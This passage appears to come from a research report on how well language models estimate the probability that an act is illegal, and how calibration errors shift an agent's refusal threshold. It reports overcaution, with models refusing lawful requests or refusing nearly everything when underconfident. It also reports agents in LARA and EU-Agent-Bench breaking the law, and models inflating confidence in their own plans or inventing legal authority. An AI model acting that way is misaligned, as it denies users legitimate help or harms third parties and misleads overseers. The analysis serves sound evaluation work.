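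When the sets of questions differ, something other than difficulty may have caused the change. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, a test that can vary difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex and minimum age, and the model estimates the age at death and gives a probability that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supply the correct probability. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the correct figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%.

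If the same pattern holds for legal verdicts, the model's confidence in "lawful" would be too low on easy requests and too high on hard ones. For an easy request with an 8% probability of being illegal, the model's estimate would be 19.5%, the error found at 20 years, and the café owner would face needless refusals. For hard requests, if the model's confidence in "lawful" is 85% but such verdicts are right only 60% of the time, its estimate of the risk would be 15% instead of 40%. A single adjustment applied to every request could reduce one of these errors while making the other worse.

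Reasoning models did much better than chat models on LifeEval. Their ECE averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, and the correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48.

A second test, reported in *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), gives more modest support for reasoning. Fifteen models answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions three times each and stated their confidence. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the recall of particular words from well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at the high setting, at 0.121.

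Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103. Random guessing with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, even though it was newer than several of the others, so a newer model isn't necessarily well calibrated.

These Brier scores reflect accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. Its actual score was only 0.04 better. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, answered only 70.5% correctly but scored 0.105, compared with the 0.208 they would have scored by stating 70.5% every time. The volunteer was therefore much better than Gemini at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is the ability a refusal threshold depends on.

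### Judging an answer as one's own

Chat models read conversations in which markers separate the user's messages from the model's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used these markers to test whether models rate an answer more highly when it appears to be their own. They placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. The table shows how much higher the confidence and the ECE were when the answer was in the model's turn.

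| Way of measuring confidence | Confidence, six open-weight models | ECE, six open-weight models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +15.8 points | +9.8 points | +7.6 points | +7.7 points |
| Stated percentage | +18.1 points | +17.9 points | +11.2 points | +8.7 points |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 points | +26.1 points | +22.2 points | +11.3 points |

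The ECE columns also show that presenting the answer as the user's improves calibration without retraining. The benefit varies widely between models. With stated percentages, the confidence gap was 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model and under 2 points for the larger Llama 3.1. The change only partly corrects the confidences, which still added up to between 135% and 243% across four mutually exclusive answers.

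In the main experiment the researchers inserted every possible answer in turn, so the model would not have chosen most of its "own" answers. The effect also appeared with open-ended questions and mathematics problems, though it was often smaller. Similarly, an agent that is asked whether deleting the e-mails is legal after it has planned to delete them is judging its own plan.

This result may be surprising, since models often lean towards agreeing with users. But the user in these experiments only supplied an answer and did not argue for it. An owner who insists that "my lawyer says it's fine" might well push the estimate the other way.

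In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked for confidence separately from the answers. They showed Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o ten questions at a time, asked how many the model could answer correctly, and used a separate prompt to get the answers. The usual method asks for an answer and a confidence together. Averaged over nine combinations of subject and level, asking separately lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 23 points to 13 for GPT-4o, from 27 to 14.5 for Llama and from 33 to 14 for Claude. (The paper's own summary column appears to swap the averages for Claude and GPT-4o.) For all three models, inferring confidence from three sampled answers did worse than asking once.

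Almost all of the improvement came from hard questions. On expert-level chemistry, GPT-4o's ECE dropped from 48.5 points to 16.1, but on high-school biology it rose from 2.9 to 6.1, and Llama's rose from 2.1 to 10.3. The method also gives one figure for ten questions, whereas a refusal rule requires one for each act. The idea of asking for a probability before the model commits to a verdict still carries over.

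Xu and colleagues also found that telling a model to answer as an expert raised its confidence and telling it to answer as a layman lowered it, but accuracy changed little. Opening a legal prompt with "You are a leading attorney" could therefore change the estimate without improving it.

### Forecasting real events

Forecasting prediction market questions is the closest general equivalent to predicting a ruling. Each question has two possible outcomes, an outside authority eventually settles it, and a good forecaster has to weigh incomplete evidence. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) and Nel's study tested models on such questions under different conditions. In the table, "base rate" is a forecaster that always gives the overall share of "yes" outcomes as its probability.

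| Study | Questions | Material the models received | Best Brier score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nel | 300 | question and rules for settling it | 0.227 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.240 for the base rate |
| Li and colleagues | about 1,500 recent ones, out of 3,000 | question only | 0.183 (Claude Opus 4.1) | 0.216 for the base rate |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,367 events | question, news and market prices | 0.184 (GPT-5) | 0.187 for the market |

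The questions differ between rows, so each score should be compared only with the comparison figure in its own row. Models given little more than the question barely improved on the base rate. In the study by Li and colleagues, all four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1. Even this small improvement over the base rate may be inflated. The questions counted as recent were settled on or after 30 June 2025, but three of the four models had training data that extended past that date, so they may have seen some of the answers.

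When the models were given news and prices, they roughly matched the market. They were also well calibrated. Among the five models Yang and colleagues highlight, the ECE ranged from 0.041 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.067 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.069 for the market. But the prices they were given already combine the judgment of many bettors. In a separate experiment on 100 events, forecasts were best when the models had both news and prices and worst when they had neither.

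For a refusal rule, the results favour giving the model the facts and the relevant law instead of relying on what it remembers. They don't show that it would then do as well on legal questions. Three quarters of the events in the third study were about sports, which don't require interpreting a statute. Legal questions such as whether a café may delete its e-mails also have no market price.

### How much the wording matters

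A probability that changes with the phrasing of the prompt is a poor basis for a threshold. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) measured how much confidence estimates change when only the instructions are reworded. They tested five confidence methods and nine models on 1,000 questions from each of four collections. Seven versions of the confidence prompt differed in the term they used ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence") or in the form of the answer, which could be a number from 0 to 1, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100%, or a phrase from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

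On average, stated confidence was the method most sensitive to rewording. P(True) and ordinary token probabilities were steadier, and methods that adjust or predict confidence with a separately trained component were steadiest. For one answer by GPT-4o, about a children's television series, the stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 depending on the wording. If the answer had been "lawful", the probability of illegality would have ranged from 95% to 5%. This example was not typical. For a wrong answer by a Mistral model, the range was only 0.80 to 1.00.

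A method can be steady by always returning 50%, so Xia and colleagues also checked whether confidence changed when the answer did. The trained methods' confidence changed little. Stated confidence also did badly. In one example, GPT-4o gave 90% to the correct answer, "ovary", and 95% to the incorrect "Fallopian", while P(True) gave them 100% and 0%. An auditor should run both checks on a refusal rule. Rephrasing the deletion request should leave the estimate roughly unchanged, and adding that a customer has threatened to sue should raise it.

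Yang and colleagues found, more reassuringly, that most models' calibration stayed stable when the prompt changed. The two findings are compatible, because if rewording pushes some estimates up and others down, the average over many questions may hardly change even though the decision on a particular request flips. A stable average doesn't help the person whose request the agent refuses. The next section covers the same instability in legal answers.

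### A recommended procedure

The steps below combine the findings above, which come from separate studies, mostly of general-knowledge questions, so a builder should test the combination on legal cases before relying on it.

1. Describe the act, supply the known facts and the relevant law, and ask how likely it is that a fully informed tribunal would find the act illegal. Tell the model to list any decisive facts that are missing and to allow for them in its estimate. The forecasting tests show how much supplied evidence helps, and the results for Jev show that confidence can stay high without it.

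2. Put the question in a new conversation, as a description of someone else's proposed act, and leave out any expert role. This keeps the model from rating its own plan and avoids the shift in confidence that Xu and colleagues found with such roles.

3. Use a reasoning model at a medium or high setting. Have it set out the arguments on both sides and then give a probability, without announcing a verdict first. Reasoning improved calibration on LifeEval and, up to a point, in ConfidenceBench. Leaving out the verdict gives the model no answer of its own to defend.

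4. Ask for the probability of "illegal" and the probability of "lawful" as two labelled figures, with decimals allowed. Repeat the request if they don't add up to 100%, or if the higher figure contradicts the written reasoning. This catches the confusion in Nel's results. Decimals make a cut-off of 1% usable, though only testing can show whether the difference between 0.5% and 1.5% means anything.

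5. Repeat the question in several fixed wordings, some asking whether the act is lawful and others whether it is illegal, and take the median. If seven wordings give 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 40%, the median is 2% and the mean is 7.3%, so one stray reply can decide the outcome if the rule uses the mean. But the stray reply may also have picked up a real problem. When the estimates fall on both sides of the cut-off, the agent should ask for more facts or refer the request to a person.

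6. Where the budget allows, get a second estimate from a decision model and log both. The extra cost is tiny, and a large disagreement is another reason to have a person look at the request.

7. Keep the model version, reasoning setting and wordings fixed, and repeat the calibration test whenever one of them changes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Opus 4.6 show that a newer model can give worse probabilities than an older one.

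## What tests on legal questions have found

Most of the tests behind that procedure used science questions, trivia or betting markets. Fewer have used legal questions, and nearly all of those measure a model's confidence in its answers to questions such as which precedent a court relied on or which party should win, not its estimate of the probability that a particular act is illegal. They are still useful, because a model that gives wrong legal answers with high confidence probably can't reliably estimate that probability either.

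Dahl, Magesh and colleagues found in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) that general-purpose models hallucinated (made up or misstated material) on at least 58% of legal queries. Magesh and colleagues (2025) found hallucinations on 17% to 33% of queries to commercial legal research tools, which look up sources before answering. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) compared eight generations of ChatGPT models and found no consistent decline in made-up citations. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. By October 2026, one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, including 933 in which the cited authority was real but did not support the point.

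### When the right precedent is missing

Demir's own experiment, from October 2026, tests whether models notice when none of the available authorities fits. It uses CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions built from US court opinions. When a court cites an earlier case, it often briefly states the holding, which is what that case decided. Each question gives a passage with that statement removed, and the model has to pick the missing statement from five candidates.

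Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and made it the right answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions by replacing the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Six generative models, the ordinary kind that write text, and four decision models answered every question.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
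| Jev 1.14 | decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | generative | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
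| GPT-4o-mini | generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it also rejected the right holding in about a quarter of the questions that had one. Gemini 3.8 Flash balanced these two errors better than any of the decision models. When pplx-decider's cut-off was set so that it wrongly chose "none" as often as Gemini did, it recognized 57.7% of the questions without a right holding, compared with Gemini's 62.2%.

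Decision models have the advantage of letting a builder choose the cut-off. The probability they assigned to "none" separated the two kinds of question fairly well, with C-statistics from 0.73 to 0.89.

The same fault could affect the deletion request. If the agent searches for rules on keeping e-mails and the results don't include the one for medical devices, it may apply the closest rule it found and treat the question as settled.

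In a pilot with 1,000 of the questions, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna for an answer and its confidence in that answer. The model picked a holding in 60% of the questions that had no correct one, with an average confidence of 91%. Its ECE was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions. Rejecting every answer with confidence below 90% still reduced wrong picks about as much as using a decision model as a check. But a builder needs questions with known answers to find a cut-off that works, and the pilot covered only one generative model.

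Demir also tested rules that combine two models. One rule accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed. This reduced wrong citations from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but the share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The result supports getting a second estimate from a decision model, as the procedure above recommends.

Demir compared such rules by counting a wrong citation as *k* times as bad as an unnecessary review, so *k* corresponds to *L*/*C* in the first section. At *k* = 10, where the formula gives a cut-off of about 9%, the best rule for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person. Wrong citations then fell to about 2% or less. At the valve maker's ratio of 999, a rule based on estimates of this quality might send nearly everything to a person.

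The results may understate what generative models can do. Most of the six were their developers' smaller models, and those with a reasoning setting ran at the lowest level above "none". Demir used one prompt for each type of model and created the missing authority artificially. In practice, a precedent can also fail because a later court overruled it or it comes from the wrong jurisdiction.

### Confidence in legal verdicts

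In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) asked for verdicts on the facts of a case, which is closer to what a refusal rule does. They wrote 60 short cases on Indian contract law, based on real disputes with the names removed, and gave them to three consumer services: ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, Perplexity's search-based assistant, and Meta AI in WhatsApp. Each service had to give a definitive verdict on each case, cite the statute supporting it, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10.

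John and colleagues' main measure is the high-confidence error rate, the share of all cases with a wrong verdict and a confidence of at least 9. It was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. They say this is not a formal estimate of calibration, because it leaves out how often confident verdicts were right. But their totals do set an upper limit on how often that was. The last column shows this limit, which assumes that every correct verdict also had a confidence of at least 9.

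| Service | Correct verdicts | Average confidence | Wrong verdicts | Wrong at 9 or more | Highest possible accuracy at 9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 of 60 | 9.4 | 7 | 4 | 93% |
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 46 of 60 | 8.8 | 14 | 9 | 84% |
| Meta AI | 41 of 60 | 9.1 | 19 | 19 | 68% |

If a score of 9 means 90%, Meta AI was clearly overconfident, because at most 68% of its confident verdicts were right. Perplexity was also overconfident, but less so. ChatGPT's totals are compatible with good calibration. Meta AI also gave all its wrong verdicts a confidence of at least 9, so a low score never signalled a mistake.

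All three services did worst on the ten cases about a 2018 amendment that made courts more willing to order a party to perform a contract. ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. In one case, a buyer hired a third party to complete the deal without giving the seller the 30 days' written notice that the statute requires. Perplexity gave a made-up notice period of seven days, even though it can search the web.

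Another case depended on whether the amendment covers older contracts. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it does not, but recalled that ruling in late 2024, so a good answer would have called the point unsettled. Meta AI's answer treated it as settled, with a confidence of 10 out of 10.

John and colleagues suggest that the many older judgments in the training data outweigh the newer statute, but they couldn't look inside the models to check. Whatever the cause, an agent would be most likely to understate the risk where the law has recently become stricter.

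The prompt probably raised the confidence scores. It gave each service the role of a senior jurist equivalent to a Supreme Court justice, and expert roles of this kind raised confidence in the tests by Xu and colleagues. It also required a verdict, so a service could express doubt only by giving a low confidence score. After the last case, Meta AI invented 30 more, with verdicts, made-up legal authority and high confidence scores, so for that service at least, the score may have been little more than part of the answer format.

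### Stability and agreement with courts

Asking a model the same question several times should show how firm its verdict is. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) did this with 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model summarized each case in three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, changing the names and giving no hint of who had won. The researchers then asked each of three models 20 times which party should win, using identical text and settings that minimize randomness. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same.

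| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The o1 model, which can't run at those settings, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions it received. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed in the weight they gave each argument, so a person checking only one would have had no reason to suspect that the next might reach the opposite conclusion.

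The judges had also disagreed, and the summaries presented both sides as equally strong, so agreement with the courts near 50% doesn't mean that the models encode no legal knowledge.

The more serious problem for a refusal rule is that even the most stable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, predicted the courts' decisions only slightly better than chance. It gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of the questions. Using the share of its answers as a probability would give 0 or 100% for each of those questions, but its overall score implies that at most 59% of them matched the court. Sampling with more randomness would probably have produced less extreme probabilities.

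The models also agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time, much more often than they agreed with the courts. Either the summaries favoured one side or the models have the same leanings, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones score far higher on a similar test. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on 110 divided US Supreme Court cases. The models were given the facts of each case and its central yes-or-no question. On average, their answers matched the Court's in 90.9% of cases, compared with 57.3% for always giving the more common answer.

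Zheng and colleagues attribute this mostly to recall. The Court decided these cases in 2025 or earlier, and the models' training data probably included accounts of them. Given an anonymous profile of a judge's legal philosophy, the models predicted that judge's answer correctly 83% of the time for judges who wrote the Court's opinion and only 41% of the time for judges who wrote the dissent.

An auditor who tests a model on well-known rulings may therefore find it confident and correct, but learn nothing about how it would handle a new question. Rulings issued after the model's training data ends are a safer test. Changing the names is another option, but its effect depends on the task. Demir found that Gemini 3.8 Flash could pick the right holding from the citation alone 74% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But replacing every name and citation in the passages with invented ones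 lowered the ten models' accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, presumably because the passages still contained enough clues.

Zheng and colleagues also asked models and three law-trained annotators to describe judicial opinions on 14 points, such as whether the judge relied more on a law's text or on its purpose. They could answer "hard to say", and all ten models did so more often when the annotators disagreed. This result is more encouraging, because it suggests that models can recognize some contested questions when the format allows them to say so.

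The best results on predicting court outcomes come from Lera and colleagues, who used a language model to extract information from court filings but got the probabilities from a separate statistical model trained on how earlier cases had ended. Its rare forecasts above 90% for a win or a loss were nearly always right.

Its certainty also varied by area of law. Injury and other tort cases were the most predictable, and state-court cases were more predictable than federal ones. Cases involving companies and disputes over business, intellectual property and property were among the least predictable. An agent working for a business will face many questions of these less predictable kinds, so good average calibration across all civil cases would not be enough.

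### Tests of what agents do

Other tests give a model a task and check whether it breaks the law, without asking it for a probability. If an agent deletes e-mails it should have kept, it may have misjudged the risk, judged it correctly and gone ahead anyway, or never considered it. The results can't measure calibration, but they show how often the model breaks the law for any of these reasons.

Models do well when the illegality is obvious. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts that openly sought help with violating the laws of war, for example by targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90% of them, and the best refused more than 98%. Any sensible threshold would lead a model to refuse these prompts, because the probability of illegality is close to 100%. A model that refused every question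 about warfare would have scored perfectly.

The deletion request is harder because deleting e-mails is normally lawful. *Evaluating Contextual Illegality*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, studies this kind of case through four corporate scenarios in which editing documents, trading stock, requesting payment or approving communications becomes unlawful because of circumstances such as a pending investigation or a bankruptcy filing. The researchers counted how often models helped with unlawful requests and how often they refused lawful ones, and compared the models with people.

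The best models consistently carried out the lawful requests and refused the unlawful ones. Others refused too often, and results varied considerably across scenarios and models. Reasoning models did better than others, and models did better when acting as agents than when chatting. The best results show that a model can change its decision based on a single fact. But in these scenarios the decisive fact makes the act unlawful, so they don't test whether a model can distinguish a 1% risk from a 10% one.

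Models did much worse in tests based on European law. For *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 harmless-looking requests on subjects such as data protection, copyright and consumer rights, and used a language model to expand them to 600. An agent could carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully, and the researchers compared its actions with a list based on EU legislation. Across seven models, the share of trials with no illegal action ranged from 38.1% for Qwen3 14B to 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Larger models did not do consistently better. Adding the relevant legislation to Gemini's instructions, along with an order to comply, made almost no difference.

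That last result suggests that ignorance of the law wasn't the main problem, although it comes from one model and has wide margins of error. Extra material improved the forecasting estimates in the previous section, but giving a model the text of a law doesn't guarantee that the model will follow that law.

EU-Agent-Bench's scores exclude every trial in which the agent did not take the action under test. In the worst category, only about 30% of trials remained. If an agent acted in 30 of 100 trials and broke the law in 15 of them, its published legality rate would be 50%, although it broke the law in only 15% of all trials. In the other 70, it may have refused, asked a sensible question or failed at the task. The benchmark therefore can't show how often agents refuse lawful requests, and its legality rates are of little use for judging an agent that avoids breaking the law by declining to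 act.

*Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes LARA, a test released in May 2026 that uses newer models. An agent works in a simulated business with e-mail, customer records and a telephone. It receives instructions that would normally be fine but in this setting require it to break EU law. A panel of AI judges reads the transcript and decides whether the agent broke the law.

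Aithos, which built the test, reports in *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* that average compliance ranged from 7% to 54% across twelve models. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, broke the law 46% of the time.

The results may differ from those in the corporate scenarios because of the areas of law, the models, or the pressure on the agent. In LARA the agent can't reach its goal without breaking the law, so the test contains no lawful requests to refuse by mistake. An agent that declined every request, including the café owner's, would get a perfect score. The low scores are still alarming, because most agents evidently did not decline when they should have. But a builder can't use these scores to choose a cut-off without knowing how many lawful requests the same agents would refuse.

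### How well lawyers forecast

The alternative to a model's estimate is usually a lawyer's, and lawyers aren't especially good at forecasting their own cases. Lera and colleagues cite Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) as evidence that these forecasts are often poorly calibrated, and Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) and Kiser and colleagues (2008) as evidence that litigants and their lawyers tend to be self-serving and overconfident.

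This makes lawyers a lower standard than one might expect, but these studies are only loosely comparable to the café's e-mails. The lawyers in them had taken a side and wanted to win. A lawyer who advises on an act before it happens has less reason for wishful thinking, though a client eager for a "yes" can encourage it. Litigated cases also tend to be harder than everyday requests. An agent judging its own plan may be as prone to wishful thinking as the lawyers were, since models rate answers more highly when the answers appear to be their own.

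A fair comparison would give lawyers and models the same requests and facts, and ask both for the probability that the act is illegal. The human comparison in *Evaluating Contextual Illegality* comes closest, but it only compares decisions to refuse. It can show whether people refuse the right requests, but not whether about 5% of the acts they give a 5% chance of being illegal are illegal.

### From confidence in an answer to a probability of illegality

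None of the confidence figures above converts directly into a probability that an act is illegal. Demir's questions are about holdings. Many of the Indian questions are about whether a contract is binding, but an agreement can be void without being a crime. In the appeals cases, the answer is the winning party, who may have won on a procedural point. The conduct tests use acts with a known legal status, but they don't require models to give a probability.

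Researchers could easily combine the two approaches by taking scenarios like the corporate ones, asking the model for a probability of illegality before it acts, and comparing its estimate with the legal answer. They would need many more than four scenarios, including some in which the known facts leave the answer uncertain.

The nearest exception to this gap is a test of compliance with the EU's AI Act. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, such as software for credit scoring or for dispatching ambulances. Some systems complied with the relevant article of the Act, and others broke it in ways meant to be subtle. Three people with legal training rated each excerpt from 1, for a very low probability of compliance, to 5, for a very high one. Ten models then did the same. A low probability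 of compliance is a high probability of illegality, so these ratings are close to the estimate that a sliding threshold requires.

The best models came close to the experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the experts' median rating on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. Some other models tended to rate compliance too high. OpenAI's o3 mini rated it higher than the experts on 54.2% of the excerpts and lower on only 1.7%, and its ratings were 0.74 points too high on average. GPT-4o's were 0.46 points too high. A refusal rule that used either model's ratings would understate the risk and allow too much. GPT-5 had almost no bias, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were slightly stricter than the experts.

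Marino and colleagues tried to correct GPT-4o's bias by telling it to be harsh and critical. This lowered its ratings and reduced the bias, but GPT-4o did worse on all three of their other measures of agreement and was no better at distinguishing compliant systems from the rest.

The experts' ratings are opinions that could not be checked against court rulings, because the AI Act was so new that courts had not yet interpreted it. The experts agreed only moderately, and two of them leaned strongly in opposite directions. They rated one credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that answers "very high probability of compliance" gets full marks, even though one of the three experts thought a violation very likely. With a refusal threshold of 10%, that expert's dissent would be a good reason to decline.

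The scale is also too coarse for a sliding threshold. It attaches no percentages to its ratings, and the top rating could cover both a 0.1% and a 5% probability of illegality. Under the first section's formula, those two probabilities lead to different decisions whenever an illegal act is between 19 and 999 times as bad as a needless refusal. Even a model that matched the experts on every excerpt might not help choose between those decisions.

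## What a calibration error does to the decision

In the tests on the EU's AI Act, o3 mini rated compliance too high and so understated the risk of illegality. Such an error does harm only when it changes what the agent does. Whether it does depends on the cut-off and on the size and direction of the error. A simple model of the error makes it possible to calculate the effect.

### A model of the error

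The log-odds from the first section are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, so the log-odds are about −4.6. They are 0 for 50%, about −2.2 for 10% and about −6.9 for 0.1%. Going from 10% to 1% lowers the log-odds by about as much as going from 1% to 0.1%, which makes log-odds suitable for a rule whose cut-off may fall by a factor of ten at a time.

The model of the error is a straight line on that scale:

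log-odds(stated) = *a* + *b* × log-odds(true).

The true probability here is the share of acts that would prove illegal among all acts that look the same on the known facts. The estimates are calibrated when *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. They are overconfident when *b* is above 1 and underconfident when it is below 1. The term *a* is a one-sided bias, so a negative *a* lowers every estimate of illegality. The line in the first section predicted the outcome from the stated probability, which is the reverse of the direction used here, so *b* = 1/β and *a* = −α/β. For example, a slope β of 0.5 corresponds to a *b* of 2.

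The true probability in the deletion request is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. An overconfident model with *b* = 2 squares those odds, which gives 1 to 2,401, or an estimate of 0.04%. An underconfident model with *b* = 0.5 takes their square root, which gives 1 to 7, or 12.5%. If the cut-off is 10% for the café and 0.1% for the valve maker, the overconfident model lets the agent delete the valve maker's patient complaints, and the underconfident model makes it refuse to delete the café's newsletters.

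Correcting a model's probability estimates with a straight line is a simplification, but it often removes most of the calibration error. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted a line to the estimates from each of seven language models. Using these lines to adjust the estimates reduced calibration error by a factor of 5 to 11 in the four models without special training, and 1.3 to 3.1 in the three trained ones.

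The line fails when a higher estimate doesn't reliably mean a higher true probability. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) found many such cases among four models' confidence scores. No single pair of *a* and *b* fits such a model, and acts it rates at 2% could be less likely to be illegal than acts it rates at 1%.

### The effective threshold

An agent with cut-off *t* declines when the stated probability is at least *t*. In log-odds, this means

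*a* + *b* × log-odds(true) ≥ log-odds(*t*).

Subtracting *a* and dividing by *b*, which is positive, gives

log-odds(true) ≥ (log-odds(*t*) − *a*) / *b*.

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the effective threshold, the true probability at which the agent starts to decline. For a cut-off of 1% and *b* = 2, the right-hand side is −4.6/2 = −2.3, which gives an effective threshold of 9.1%.

| Intended cut-off | Overconfident (*a* = 0, *b* = 2) | Underconfident (*a* = 0, *b* = 0.5) | Too low throughout (*a* = −1, *b* = 1) | Too high throughout (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) |
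|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 10% | 25% | 1.2% | 23% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 0.01% | 2.7% | 0.37% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.0001% | 0.27% | 0.04% |

A one-sided bias multiplies the odds at the cut-off by the same factor however grave the harm. With *a* = −1 the factor is about 2.7 in every row, as if the builder had judged every illegal act to be 2.7 times less bad. This makes the cut-off wrong, but it still varies with the gravity of the harm as intended.

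An error in *b* distorts the effective threshold more as the cut-off falls. With *b* = 2, the odds at the effective threshold are 3 times too high for a cut-off of 10%, 10 times too high for 1% and 32 times too high for 0.1%. Lowering the cut-off from 10% to 0.1% lowers the effective threshold only from 25% to 3.1%, so overconfidence removes most of the extra caution that the sliding threshold should add in serious cases. The agent behaves as if the ratio *L*/*C* were its square root, which reduces the valve maker's ratio from 999 to about 32. Underconfidence with *b* = 1/2 squares the ratio to almost a million, and the agent refuses practically everything.

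The two kinds of error can also cancel at one cut-off. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* explains that psychologists describe how people distort probabilities with a similar line, which leaves one probability, the fixed point, unchanged. Suppose a model has *b* = 2 and a positive *a* that puts its fixed point at 1%. The errors then cancel at a 1% cut-off, but the effective threshold is 3.2% at a 10% cut-off and 0.32% at a 0.1% cut-off. The agent is therefore too strict in mild cases and too lenient in grave ones, and an audit that tested it only at 1% would miss both problems.

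Some conventional statistical models for medical prediction have had values of *b* near 2 and 0.5. In *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*, the average slope β was 0.41, so *b* was about 2.4. In *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures*, three of the five models had slopes between 1.41 and 2.41, so their *b* was between about 0.4 and 0.7.

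*SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, a health-screening study, reports calibration intercepts and slopes for language models. On its first test set, GPT had an intercept of −0.95 and a slope of 0.89, and Gemini had an intercept of −1.21 and a slope of 1.04. Treated as fitted lines, these give a *b* close to 1 and an *a* of about 1.1, so both models overstated the odds roughly threefold near the middle of the scale. If the lines hold at probabilities that low, a 1% cut-off would have an effective threshold of about 0.6% with GPT and 0.25% with Gemini.

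A model's calibration error on one subject does not reliably predict its error on another. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that tends to be overconfident on questions from the betting site Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a source of economic statistics.

The general observation that language models tend to hedge towards 50% doesn't establish a particular system's calibration error either. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) starts from that observation and tries an adjustment from earlier work that would be right if *b* were about 0.58. The adjustment made the system's forecasts slightly worse, raising the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

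The legal tests in the previous section don't supply *a* and *b* for the probability of illegality, so a builder has to measure both for the system and the kinds of request in question.

### What one wrong decision costs

Suppose the loss is *L* = 99 for performing an illegal act and *C* = 1 for declining a lawful one, so the cut-off is 1%. A request has a 5% true probability of illegality. A model with *b* = 2 squares the odds from 1 to 19 to 1 to 361. Its estimate is therefore 0.28%, which is below the cut-off, so the agent goes ahead. The expected loss is 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, compared with 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for declining, so the calibration error raises the expected loss by 4.

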